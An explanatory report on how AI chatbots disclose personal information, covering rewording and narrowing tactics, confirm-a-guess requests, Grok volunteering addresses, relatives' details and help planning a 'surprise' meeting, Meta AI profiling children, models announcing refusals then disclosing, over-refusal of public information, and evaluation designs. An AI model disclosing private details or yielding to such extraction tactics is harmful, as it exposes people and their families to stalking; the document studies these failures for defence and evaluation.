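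In the studies above, the task stayed the same while its wording or setting changed. A secondary request changes the task itself.

The simplest kind is a follow-up after a refusal, which is often short and may not mention the person or an address because earlier messages already did. On its own, it hardly resembles a privacy request. The model has to infer what the user still wants from the rest of the conversation, and training on single questions does little to train this.

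A narrower question asks for only part of the detail, such as the district or the side of the street. Each part seems too vague to protect, but together they can reveal all of it. Nora Tellwright, the invented clinic employee, lives on a street of sixty houses. One yes-or-no answer can halve the possibilities to thirty, and six such answers are enough to identify one house among as many as 64. A model that judges each answer separately would treat all six as harmless.

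A user can also supply a guess and ask the model to confirm it. The reply may be a single word, with no address in it for a grader or an output check to find. If the model says no to every wrong address but declines to comment on the correct one, the refusal reveals where Nora lives, so the model has to respond the same way to right and wrong guesses. OpenAI's exception for material that the user supplies doesn't cover this, because the user doesn't know whether the guess is correct.

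Finally, the model may need the detail for another task. A user might ask for a ready-to-post letter to Varrow, which requires an address even though the user never asks for it directly. Ordinary training includes many requests for letters, and filling in details such as the address is normally helpful.

University of Washington students, whose research Guo covered in *MIT Technology Review*, tried requests like these on Gemini and ChatGPT in spring 2026. In one test, a chatbot said it couldn't provide a personal detail and then disclosed it. In another, a chatbot gave an address after the student narrowed the search. The university's Security and Privacy Research Lab describes the research as ongoing. These two cases show that such disclosures happen, but not how often.

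The reason a model gives for not answering may help explain the denial. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the refusals of 16 models by stated reason: inability to help, a policy against it, the request being wrong, or no reason at all. Most of the models mainly responded that the request was wrong. A response that a phone number can't be found states an inability and doesn't address whether the user should have the number. If a later message prompts a better search and the number turns up, nothing earlier in the conversation marks it as off limits. Li and colleagues also warn that models often don't do what they announce. Some declare a refusal and then provide the content anyway, so the researchers classified each response by what it contained.

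There are also two possible explanations for why the model gave the address after a narrower search. The new wording may have looked less like a privacy request, which would mean refusal training failed. Or the original search may have returned pages about several people with the same name, so the model had no address to withhold until the student narrowed it down. Checking what the search tool returned each time would settle the question, because if the right page was there from the start, the wording made the difference.

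### Ten wordings of one request

Most people ask once, but a stalker can keep rewording the request. Suppose a model refuses each of ten wordings 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that it refuses all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a request that succeeds in one wording always succeeds in the other nine, the chance is 95%. For 1,000 people whose addresses the model could find, trying all ten wordings would expose about 400 of them in the first case and about 50 in the second.

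Repeated runs of the same wording mostly fail together, though not always. In Larsen's detailed test of Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 83.1% of the time overall, and 68% of the requests got the same result in all 20 runs. That share would be about 2% if failures were independent and 100% if they coincided perfectly.

Failures seem more scattered when the wording itself changes. The models in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* refused more than 94% of the time. If the same requests had failed under every wording, failures would have affected at most 6% of the original requests, but they affected about a third. Independent failures would have affected more than that if each request had enough variants. At a 6% failure rate, they would have affected 46% of requests with ten variants each and 71% with twenty. Failures also clustered by topic, with none for working malware, which counts against independence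 too.

A mixture of easy and hard cases is more realistic than either extreme. Suppose the model always refuses for 800 of the 1,000 people, and refuses each wording only 75% of the time for the other 200. The average refusal rate is still 95%. After ten wordings for each person, the model will have exposed about 189 of those 200, each of whom had a 94% chance of exposure. The average doesn't show that this group exists or who is in it. They might be people with unusual names, or people whose addresses tend to come up in requests for something else.

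### When a different answer is right

A model that treated all similarly worded requests alike would get many of them wrong. For example, requests for the mayor's office number and for her personal one differ by only a word or two, yet OpenAI's rule rightly treats them differently.

To tell whether a difference in a chatbot's answers is justified or arbitrary, one can change a single thing about a request and check whether the change affects any of Nissenbaum's five details: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, or the terms on which it is shared.

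| Change | What it affects | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| From the mayor's office number to her personal mobile | Type of information | Yes |
| From an estate agent's advertised number to a tenant's | Subject and terms | Yes |
| From a summary for the user to a message to a stranger | Recipient | Often, towards more caution |
| The user mentions wanting to frighten the person | Terms | Yes, towards refusal |
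| The user claims to be the person's sister | Nothing the model can check | No |
| Synonyms, another language, sample answers or a second try | Nothing | No |

By this test, most of the variation in the studies is arbitrary. Tools are a partial exception, since sending a message adds a new recipient. But that is a reason for models to refuse more often when they have tools, and they refused less often.

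The row in which the user claims to be a sister is the most debatable. A neighbour who knows the family and recognises her might reasonably tell her where Varrow lives. The model can't recognise her, so it should give her claim no more weight than any other story.

Sensible people disagree about whether a chatbot should disclose borderline details, such as a sole trader's home address. Either answer may be defensible, but alternating between them at random isn't. A user who is refused can ask again, and a disclosure can't be taken back, so a model that answers inconsistently will eventually disclose the detail to anyone persistent enough.

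A model can be consistent without being safe. Gemma 3 12B was the most consistent of the four models Larsen tested, but it refused the smallest share of harmful requests, at 78.5%. Qwen 3 8B was less consistent and refused 92.5%. Evaluators who score consistency therefore need both pairs of requests that should get the same answer and pairs that should get different ones. If they used only the first kind, a model could pass by refusing everything.

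## Details nobody asked for, and the relatives they expose

A volunteered detail is personal information that a chatbot gives without being asked for it, such as a phone number given along with an address. Some volunteered details concern a third party, meaning someone other than the user and the person asked about, usually a relative or a person with the same name. In Harrison Dupré's test, Grok volunteered many details, including many about third parties.

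### The 33 names

In December 2025, Harrison Dupré gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for each person's address.

| What Grok returned | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Correct, current home address | 10 |
| Home address that was once correct | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses and other details of different people | "A dozen" |
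| Flat refusal | 1 |

If "a dozen" means exactly 12, the results add up to 34, so at least one name belongs in two rows. Twice, Grok offered a choice of two answers, both lists of people with contact details, and one list included the right person's current address. That result could count both as a correct address and as a list of strangers. Or "a dozen" may loosely mean 11, which would make the total 33. The main finding is the same either way.

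Ten out of 33 is 30%. Adding the outdated addresses brings the total to 17, just over half. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, ten out of 33 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The names were probably not random, because Harrison Dupré needed to know the correct addresses to check the answers.

Harrison Dupré asked only for addresses, but Grok often added current phone numbers, email addresses and accurate lists of relatives with their addresses. Given only one person's first and last name, it returned their current home address, previous addresses, work address, email address and phone number, all accurate. Another answer named several of the person's relatives, including children. Harrison Dupré describes such additions as frequent but doesn't count them, so their rate can't be compared with the 30%.

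ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests and so exposed no relatives. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how many names she tried on them, so they can't be compared precisely with Grok.

Grok also volunteered help with using the information. *Privacy concerns raised as Grok AI found to be a stalker's best friend* (Cluley, 2025) summarises a second Futurism investigation. When a tester mentioned wanting to surprise a classmate, Grok offered to map the classmate's schedule and suggested ways to make a meeting look accidental. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined identical prompts, and some encouraged the tester to seek mental health support. Adding a schedule to an address is more dangerous than adding a phone number, because a stalker then knows when to be there.

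### Later evidence about Grok

The next public case, in February 2026, was the performer's. According to the AI Incident Database, she said that she had worked to keep her legal name and birthdate private, that Grok disclosed both without being asked, and that people then reposted stolen content under her legal name.

By May, Grok was refusing at least some requests, including Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak's request for his own phone number. If Grok had still been refusing only one name in 33, it would have had about a 3% chance of refusing the single name he tried, so either its safeguards or the kind of request was probably different. We also can't learn about volunteered details from his test, because Grok volunteers hardly any when it refuses a request.

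Nobody appears to have repeated the test of 33 names on a recent version of Grok, so the December result is a poor description of Grok now. One journalist's phone number is also far too little evidence that xAI has fixed the problem.

### Why answers overshoot

Models volunteer these details partly because training rewards completeness. Graders tend to prefer fuller answers and may not notice what the extra sentences disclose. Suppose a user asks where Ilse Corrant, an invented accountant, works. An answer that names only her employer scores 0.7 for helpfulness. Another adds her town, her personal email address and her husband's name, and scores 0.9. If the grader is looking only for home addresses, both answers score 1 for safety. When the reward is the product of the two scores, as in OpenAI's safe-completion training, the longer answer gets 0.9 and the shorter one 0.7. If the grader instead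 lowers the longer answer's safety score to 0.5 because it includes the email address and the husband's name, that answer's reward falls to 0.45, below the shorter answer's 0.7.

Training on comparisons between answers can have the same blind spot. Developers commonly ask users to choose between two answers and train the model on their choices. Grok offered Harrison Dupré two answers, and both were lists of people's contact details. Even if xAI trains on such choices, picking either list could not have taught Grok to leave the contact details out, because this kind of training relies on the differences between the two answers.

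The pages a chatbot reads also make it more likely to give details nobody asked for. A data broker's page typically lists a person's relatives next to the address, and a model that summarises the page will tend to include them. An experiment on a related task suggests that models readily use what they find. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gave fifteen configurations of AI models 822 synthetic interview transcripts, each grounded in public information about a real person, and tested whether the models could identify that person. Once a search result contained the right person, the models identified them in more than 88% of cases. Identifying an interviewee is different from copying a list of relatives, but in both cases the information is in the model's input and only the model's own behaviour keeps it out of the answer.

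That restraint mostly operates once, in the opening words of the reply. Suppose the developer's scoring favors refusal when the chance of disclosing something private is above 20%. A user asks for a work phone number, which has a 5% chance of being private, so the model begins to answer. It then adds six more details, each with the same 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the seven is private is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The phone number alone was below the threshold for refusal, but the full reply exceeds it.

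Ambiguous names lead models to disclose too much in a different way. When eight people share a name and nothing distinguishes them, a model that picks one has a one-in-eight chance of being right, while a model that lists all eight is certain to include the right person. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours the list, even though the list exposes seven people the user never asked about. Grok repeatedly gave such lists and only then asked for more information to refine the search, when it should have asked first. ChatGPT also exposed a namesake, on a small scale, when it gave Novak that person's number.

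### Why relatives are a special case

Most safeguards depend on the name in the request. A blocklist of names, or a model trained to refuse questions about particular people, will not protect a sister whom nobody has mentioned. OpenAI's privacy rule does cover her, because it protects everybody's private details. But a model that has accepted a request because it concerns a public figure may not apply the rule to each relative in the answer. For example, a senator's salary is fair to report, but the model may also name the school that the senator's son attends, which should stay private.

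A relative's details can also reveal where the subject of a query lives. Suppose Nora Tellwright, the clinic employee from the aggregation example, persuades every data broker to delete her record. Her sister Hanna Orrow's record still lists Nora as a relative and gives their shared address on Tansy Lane. A chatbot that declines to give Nora's address but mentions Hanna's has still disclosed where Nora lives. Similarly, if a woman moves away to escape a stalker but her parents stay where they were, their details can help him reach her. Even if he can't find her new flat, he can phone her parents or wait for her to visit them.

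Doxxing can make targets of relatives too. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) reports the experiences of 18 people who had been doxxed on social media in mainland China. Most incidents began as online arguments, though some grew out of breakups or disputes at work or school. The doxxers usually circulated several kinds of information together, most often real names, phone numbers, home addresses, identity numbers, and schools or workplaces. One participant said a business rival had exposed his parents' contact details, after which callers persistently harassed the family.

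A study of victims can't show how often exposure leads to harassment, but this one does show that a relative's phone number is useful to a hostile person. The doxxers' packages of information also look a lot like the ones Grok assembled, except that a person had to put them together.

Blocking every mention of family would go too far. The name of a president's husband is public knowledge, and someone tracing their family tree has to ask about relatives. It matters whether the relative has their own public role in the subject or appears in the answer only because they were mentioned on the same page. Children almost never have such a role, and they can't meaningfully consent to appearing in an answer about a parent.

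### When the product suggests the question

In early September 2026, a mother in Utah posted an Instagram video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. The video also appeared on Facebook, where Meta AI, the chatbot built into Meta's social networks, suggested that she ask who the child passenger was. As Harrison Dupré reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026), the mother had not said her daughter's name in the video. To see what would happen, she accepted the suggestion, and Meta AI named both the girl and her sister.

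Meta AI then suggested more questions. In response to one about the girls' ages, it compiled a timeline from birthday posts and birth announcements, including a grandmother's post about a newborn. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, in *Annenin paylaşımı Meta'yı değişikliğe zorladı*, adds that Meta AI estimated which school year the girls were in and listed books and beaches they liked and trails they had hiked. Meta AI next suggested asking where the mother lived, and tried to work that out from old and new posts.

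No single post contained all of this. The mother had been careful, and most of the information seems to have come from relatives celebrating a birth or a birthday. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children from Social Media Posts* (2026), another entry in its incident monitor, likewise describes the suggested questions as combining personal data from multiple sources.

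Meta disputes parts of the story. The mother told Harrison Dupré that none of the posts still on the account made her daughters' names public. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did Meta Change Its AI After Tracking Children's Data?* (2026), Meta said the chatbot may have drawn on videos in which she had named them. She also said Meta AI showed her a family photograph she had deleted years earlier. Meta replied that she had deleted it shortly before making her video about the incident, and that a temporary fault had kept it visible.

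The company's broader defence is that Meta AI answers only from posts that the person asking can already see. This is a real protection, and it limits what the case proves, because the mother could presumably see family posts that a stranger could not. Her screenshots therefore don't show what a stranger would have received. But permission to view each post doesn't settle whether combining them is acceptable. A grandmother who announces a birth to her friends does not expect software to combine the announcement years later with a hiking photograph and a school-year estimate. If the relatives' posts were public, anyone who saw the video could have obtained much the same profile.

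Meta admitted that the feature had "missed the mark", said it should never have suggested such personal questions, and changed it. The reported change concerns the suggestions, and it is less clear whether Meta AI would still answer the same questions if a user typed them.

Refusal training is badly suited to this case, because Meta's own software suggested the question to a user who meant no harm. The obvious safeguard is to check, before displaying a suggested question, whether a good answer would have to identify a private person. An answer to a question about an unnamed child in a car clearly would. No one had asked for the suggestion, so leaving it out would have done no harm.

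### An invented answer, field by field

Suppose a user writes that Nora Tellwright at the veterinary clinic has their dog's test results, and asks which number to call. The chatbot searches the web and replies with seven items.

| Item in the answer | Asked for? | Whom it concerns | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's phone number | Yes | The clinic | Yes |
| The clinic's opening hours | No | The clinic | Yes, they help the caller |
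| The days Nora works | No | Nora | No |
| Nora's mobile number | No | Nora | No |
| The street Nora lives on | No | Nora | No |
| Her sister's name and address | No | Hanna, and Nora, who lives there | No |
| The number of a Nora Tellwright in another town | No | A namesake | No |

The minimal answer is the clinic's number, perhaps with its opening hours. The other five items are all about people, and the user needs none of them. The days Nora works are the most debatable, since a caller might want to know when to reach her, but the clinic's receptionist can decide whether to share them.

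No sensible privacy rule would refuse this request. Every problem in the answer arises after the decision to help.

Suppose another user asks for Nora's home address and doesn't mention the clinic. The model should decline without revealing her street, her town or whether the search found anything. It also shouldn't offer her work number instead, because that would tell a stranger where she spends most of the week, and Harrison Dupré points out that a work address is itself useful to a stalker. In Sherman's trial, Gemini and ChatGPT both followed their refusals with offers to help find a business address or a public office, which is the right alternative for the mayor of Toronto but not for Nora. For her, the model could offer to help write a message that someone who knows her can pass on.

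Gemini's answer to Novak was better in this respect, because neither email address it gave shows where he is. Perplexity's answer is harder to judge, because it included his Signal username, another way of reaching him that he hadn't asked about.

### Asking which person is meant

A chatbot that finds several people with the same name can ask the user which one they mean before listing any of them. If Grok had done this, it would have avoided most of the dozen answers about other people. The user would have to send one extra message, which is a small inconvenience for someone looking for a plumber.

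A chatbot can disclose personal information when it asks which person the user means. Asking whether they mean the Nora Tellwright on Tansy Lane or the one standing for mayor already reveals a street. The chatbot should instead ask the user for something they know about the person, such as their profession, without offering options.

Before asking which person the user means, the chatbot should also decide whether it would give the requested kind of detail about anybody with that name, and ask only if it would. If the user wants a private person's home address, the answer should be no whichever person it is. Asking would only help the user narrow the search, which is how one of the University of Washington students got an address from a chatbot.

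### Leaving out what nobody requested

A simpler remedy is for the chatbot to provide only the information requested. Grok would then have left out the phone numbers, email addresses and relatives. But it would still have given all ten current home addresses, because Harrison Dupré had asked for them, so this remedy can't replace refusal.

It also needs a sensible reading of the question. *Say Something Else* proposes a standard of "information sufficiency", which means disclosing only as much as it takes to satisfy the recipient. The clinic's opening hours pass this test even though the user didn't mention them. The paper sorts earlier methods into suppression, which leaves a detail out, and generalisation, which replaces it with a vaguer one. Suppression is better for a volunteered home address, because even a street name gives too much away and the user loses nothing if the address is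 left out.

This suggests that a model should be much stricter about volunteered details than about requested ones. Under the earlier formula, a model should withhold a detail if the chance that it is private is above 20%, given weights of 1 each for a helpful answer (V) and an over-refusal (R) and 8 for a disclosure (D). The user isn't expecting a volunteered detail, so V and R are much smaller. If both are 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.2 / 8.2, or about 2.4%. A model could reasonably give a requested phone number that has a 10% chance of being private and leave out an unrequested one with the same chance.

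The approach fails when the request is broad. If a user asks for everything about Nora, nothing in the answer counts as volunteered, so the model has to apply the privacy rule to each detail instead. For a person with no public role, that may leave little to say.

### Deciding about each detail separately

Some requests cover both details that a model should give and details that it should withhold, so answering or refusing the whole request is partly wrong. OpenAI's example about the employees of Acme is one such request. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes a version from before the October 2025 revision. In the approved answer, the model declines to return private information but lists the company's well-known employees with any contact information that is general public knowledge.

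The older answer gives the user more than the October version's suggestion of a better way to approach the company, and it shows what deciding field by field looks like. It is also harder to get right, because the model has to judge which employees are well known and which of their details are public, and it could get any of those judgements wrong. A model that only suggests an approach to the company has fewer chances to expose somebody.

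Judging each detail separately also misses aggregation, where details that seem harmless alone can together reveal where Nora lives. After judging each detail, the model would have to check whom a reader could find using the complete answer. This is much easier if the model first drops the details nobody asked for, because fewer are left to combine.

### Privacy instructions

A developer can also instruct a model to respect people's privacy and leave the details to its judgement. *AgentDoxx* comes closest to measuring how well this works. With privacy instructions, some of the configurations that Wen and Li tested named nobody correctly, but the models' searches still retrieved the right person in up to 62% of the transcripts. If a model with that retrieval rate had then named the people it retrieved at the usual rate of 88%, it could have identified more than half of the people.

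So an instruction can keep a name out of an answer very effectively, but the name is still in the model's input. In a chat, the search results may stay there for the next message, and a secondary request then needs no new search. A developer who wants more protection could remove the list of relatives from a page before the model reads it. A few models would still know some of the people, since open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching.

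### Output checks and what they block

An output check can catch details the user didn't ask for, even when the request was innocent. For each detail, the check has to determine what kind of information it is, whom it concerns, and whether the user asked for it. The check can then remove the detail or have the model rewrite the answer.

I know of no published measurement of an output check on volunteered details, but figures for similar tools give some idea. If a check matched the 98% that OpenAI's Privacy Filter achieved on its benchmark, and its misses were independent, it would catch all five items about people in the clinic example about 90% of the time (0.98^5) and miss at least one in about one answer in ten. That would be a large improvement on exposing everything, though a chatbot's answers may be harder to check than the benchmark was.

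The check's mistakes mostly affect ordinary business information, because there is so much more of it. Suppose chatbots give out 1,000 phone numbers, 950 for businesses and public offices and 50 private. A check that catches 98% of the private numbers and wrongly blocks 4% of the others will stop 49 private numbers and 38 legitimate ones. More than two in five of the blocked numbers would belong to places such as pharmacies, estate agents and town halls. Removing a mayor's office number from an answer has the same effect as the refusal that OpenAI marks as a violation.

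Developers can reduce that loss by letting a requested number through if it appears on the organisation's own website, and applying the strict standard only to details the model adds. Some of the 38 would then reach the user, as would the piano tuner's advertised number.

But removing names and numbers doesn't make an answer anonymous. When Wen and Li masked the entities in a sample of their transcripts, at least one of the models they used as attackers still identified the person in 85.3% of cases. That figure probably overstates the risk for short replies, because it counts a success by any attacker and an interview contains far more clues than a typical chatbot answer. Still, a check that deletes Hanna's name could easily leave a sentence saying that the clinic's receptionist lives with her sister on a lane that floods, and a neighbour would know who that is.

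Relatives are hard for an output check to recognise. Nora and Hanna have different surnames, so if the answer mentions that a Hanna Orrow owns a house on Tansy Lane without saying that she is Nora's sister, the check will treat this as a property record about someone unrelated. To connect the two, it would need data about the family, and a developer could only provide that by compiling the kind of record that data brokers sell.

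## How evaluators test for doxxing

To test whether a chatbot doxxes people, an evaluator has to ask it about somebody and compare the answer with the truth. Asking about a real person can expose that person, and checking an address requires already knowing the correct one. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure and how many people to ask about.

### Whom to ask about

Invented people are the safest test subjects because a disclosure can't harm them. But no model has memorised anything about an invented person such as Pell Varrow, and no search tool will find a page about him, so even a chatbot without safeguards couldn't disclose a real address for him. A test with invented names can therefore show whether a model declines a type of request, but not what it would have revealed about a real person.

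An evaluator can partly solve this by supplying the details. In their test of tools, Rodríguez and colleagues gave each model the private detail it was supposed to protect. An evaluator could also build a search tool that returns made-up data-broker pages about Varrow. The model would then have an address to withhold, and the evaluator would know what each page contained. Supplying the details still doesn't test memorisation or show what a live search would find. Made-up details can also turn out to be real. For phone numbers, evaluators can avoid this by using the ones that regulators in several countries reserve for fiction, but they need to check an invented address against a map.

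Consenting volunteers make the test much more realistic because they have broker records, former addresses and relatives. They can also say which details are right. Few people will agree to take part, though, and those who do may be unusual. Someone who worries about privacy may already have removed their broker records, while a journalist such as Matt Novak leaves more traces than most people. A volunteer also can't consent on behalf of a sister whose phone number appears in the answer. Evaluators could recruit whole households, or let volunteers run the test at home and report only how many details were correct, so that the researchers never see an address.

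Evaluators can easily find public figures to use in tests and check many facts about them against published sources. OpenAI's rule allows a model to say more about public figures than about private people, so they are useful for testing over-refusal but poor stand-ins for the private group. A model may also withhold a film star's address only because it recognises the name.

The most informative test of Grok was Harrison Dupré's, which used the names of 33 private people and so showed what the chatbot did with real records. But every such question can put another copy of somebody's address in a company's logs and in the evaluator's files. The public interest may justify that for one investigation, but repeating the test for every new model is harder to defend.

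In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the names of 50 real people from the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and asked models for 70 kinds of personal detail about them. As far as the researchers know, the emails didn't contain these details. This limits the harm, but also means the researchers couldn't use the emails to check whether an answer was true.

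Evaluators should keep the names of all test subjects from the developer. A developer that knew the names could add them to a blocklist, and its model would then get a perfect score without protecting anyone else.

### Paired questions

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) combines 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones with 200 unsafe questions for contrast, to catch models that would pass a safety test by refusing everything. The safe questions fall into ten groups of 25, two of which concern privacy. One covers information about public people and institutions, such as the address of the White House. The other covers private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

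The researchers tested three models, two of them both with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation). The table shows how many of the 25 safe questions in each privacy group the models refused.

| Model | Public: full refusals | Public: partial | Fictional: full refusals | Fictional: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 3 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
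| Llama 2 without it | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 |

GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 safe questions, and 13 of those were about fictional characters. Mistral 7B looks perfect on these questions, but without its safety prompt it also complied with the most unsafe requests. Llama 2 refused to say where the British prime minister's office was. Röttger and colleagues think it gave too much weight to the information requested and too little to the person it concerned. More generally, they blame over-refusal on models' sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

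These models are long out of date, but the paired design is still worth copying. A version for doxxing would need better pairs. Few people need James Bond's social security number, and the researchers accepted replies saying that he doesn't have one. The safe questions also leave out private people who want strangers to call them, such as estate agents, who are among the hard cases for models. A more useful pair would combine a request for an estate agent's advertised number with a request for the same agent's home address.

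Röttger and colleagues read every response themselves, because refusals take too many forms for a simple program to recognise. Two of them labelled each response, and their labels for GPT-4 matched 98.4% of the time. They used the label "partial refusal" for any mixture of refusing and answering, including a reply that first refuses and then answers anyway. Such a reply is merely annoying when the question is safe, but if the question asks for a private person's address, it reveals the address.

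### Anthropic's simulated conversations

Anthropic tests its models before release with both single requests and longer conversations. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes both kinds of test, and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives newer results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Some are harmful, and others are sensitive but fine to answer. Anthropic ran them without a system prompt through its API, the service other companies use to build products. It also ran them with the system prompt from its chatbot site, claude.ai.

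| Test | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, API | 96.67% | 94.67% |
| Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | 99.20% | 99.53% |
| Acceptable requests refused, API | 0.59% | 0% |
| Acceptable requests refused, claude.ai | 1.54% | 0.34% |

The claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%. A company that builds its own chatbot on the API writes its own system prompt, so its users may get less protection than claude.ai users do.

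These totals are a poor measure of doxxing because they combine all 16 areas. If the harmful requests were split evenly among the areas, a model could fail 40% of those in one area and lose only 2.5 points overall. Anthropic attributes most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and its previous release, Claude Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs. In one scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict and flagged many such answers. A model that refuses to give an address but then describes the neighbourhood would be making the same mistake.

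The longer conversations better reflect how a determined person behaves. Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own marking scheme, so a score for surveillance can't be compared with one for, say, election interference.

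One of the areas tested is tracking and surveillance. Anthropic substantially revised this set of conversations for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. It left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of the revised test because it had withdrawn them in response to a US export-control directive. In September it compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 did worse in this area without a system prompt. Anthropic says the claude.ai prompt helped narrow such gaps, but surveillance isn't among the areas where it reports the largest improvements.

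Anthropic's experts also read the conversations. In one, Sonnet 5 built a set of categories for profiling people but refused to sort real social media posts into them. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test of single requests would miss the relaxed limits, because it takes at least two messages to set a limit and then relax it.

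Tracking and surveillance is a broader subject than doxxing, so a model could score well on it and still reveal personal details. For example, it could refuse to help monitor a dissident but give out a private number from a staff page. The simulated users also steer the conversation towards harm, whereas chatbots often volunteer personal details to people who mean no harm. As Anthropic describes them, neither kind of test involves a live web search.

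Anthropic separately tests how its models behave when they can use a computer. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported results on 112 harmful tasks in three groups, including one on surveillance and collecting people's data without permission. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of the tasks, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each refused 79.5%, and Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5%. These rates are well below the 95% to 97% refusal rates for single requests on the API. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it fits Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that models refuse less often when they have tools.

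### What models write when they don't refuse

A refusal rate doesn't distinguish between a model that reveals a birth year and one that writes a complete profile with an address and a daily routine. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that difference in *HarmProfile*. They collected 80,539 pieces of harmful text from 23 models and sorted them into 15 categories. The privacy category has 3,907 pieces, about 5% of the total, and covers leaks of personal data, doxxing, and surveillance and stalking.

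The researchers gave each model an ordinary-looking work assignment that led it to write harmful material, and let the model choose the scenario. They rated the harmfulness of the results from 0 to 1 by averaging two scores. One came from an automated grader. The other was the share of comparisons in which a second model judged a text more harmful than one written by another of the tested models. The two scores correlated only moderately (0.41).

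Models produced their worst output in different areas. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.87 for helping people to break models' safeguards and 0.35 for copyright, so a single overall score would describe it badly. The same may be true within privacy, where a model could handle requests about stalking well and requests for contact details badly. An evaluator would need separate scores to find out. In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues tested each model on only one subject in each category. Nine models covered all 57 subjects, including doxxing.

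*HarmProfile* shows more about models' willingness to write this kind of text than about the danger to any particular person. The models invented their scenarios, so a polished profile full of false details could score higher than a plain sentence giving someone's real address, which is far more dangerous. To measure doxxing, an evaluator has to know whether the details are true.

### An auditor that knows the secret

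In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (an earlier version was called *Beyond Jailbreaking*), Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) wrote the secrets themselves so they could check whether what an AI agent disclosed was true. They gave the agent a task, such as answering an insurer's questions about a claim, and a file on the person it was serving. The file labeled which details the agent could share for that task. For example, it might be allowed to share a current diagnosis but not an inherited cancer risk.

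Another model played a user who wanted one of the protected details. A third model, the auditor, had the correct value of that detail but took no part in the conversation. After every reply, it checked whether the agent had leaked the detail explicitly, by revealing it in words, or implicitly, by giving enough clues to work it out. For example, an agent could implicitly leak that someone has depression by mentioning a prescription for an antidepressant and regular psychotherapy, without ever using the word "depression".

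To detect an implicit leak, an evaluator has a model guess the detail several times from slightly different versions of the conversation. If the same guess comes up often enough and is correct, the evaluator records a leak. Suppose a chatbot never names Nora Tellwright's street, Tansy Lane, but mentions that she lives near the clinic, on a lane that floods. If the evaluator has set the threshold at eight guesses out of ten and the model guesses Tansy Lane nine times, the chatbot's answer fails.

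A correct guess doesn't always mean the answer gave anything away. If there is only one street near the clinic, a model might guess Tansy Lane before the conversation starts. Das and colleagues' formal definition of the simulated user's goal allows for this by requiring the user's confidence to rise by a set amount from its starting level. But their auditor's rule checks only whether the final guess is confident and correct. An evaluator who borrows the rule for addresses should also record what the model guesses before reading the answer.

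In the worst of the settings tested, the agents leaked protected details in 75% of conversations. The chance of a leak on any one turn peaked after 10 to 20 exchanges and then fell, so a test that stops after three messages would miss the riskiest period. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as the questioner nearly doubled the chance of a leak compared with an 8-billion-parameter one. Because the leak rate depends on the questioner as well as the agent, evaluators should name both when they report it.

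Everything the auditor flagged was a real leak, and it missed almost none. Its task was easier because it was looking for one known detail in a file the researchers had written. Someone testing a chatbot with live search would need an equally reliable record of a real person's details, and probably of their relatives' details too.

### A refusal with a phone number in it

Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for the personal phone number of Ilse Corrant, an invented accountant. The chatbot says it can't share a private person's contact details, but adds that her brother, Joren Corrant, may be able to pass on a message, and gives his mobile number.

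| Grader | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matcher | Words that usually signal a refusal | Pass |
| Narrow answer key | Ilse's own number | Pass |
| Number detector | Any phone number | Fail |
| Disclosure grader | Any private detail about anyone | Fail, with one third party exposed |

The phrase matcher is the cheapest of these graders to run and the worst. It passes the answer based on the first sentence alone. It would also fail some good answers. If a chatbot asked how the user knew Ilse and revealed nothing, the matcher would find no refusal and might count the reply as a disclosure.

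The narrow answer key has a subtler flaw. It checks for the right kind of thing but for only one person, so it ignores her brother's privacy. The number detector correctly fails this answer, but for a poor reason, since it would also fail one that gave a pharmacy's helpline. Only the disclosure grader identifies the actual problem, that the chatbot gave a private man's mobile number to a stranger who hadn't asked for it.

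An evaluator could give this grader a list of each subject's relatives and their contact details. The grader would then detect Joren's number even in an answer that didn't call him her brother. The list is itself sensitive, so the evaluator should store it securely and delete it after the test.

### Graders that disagree

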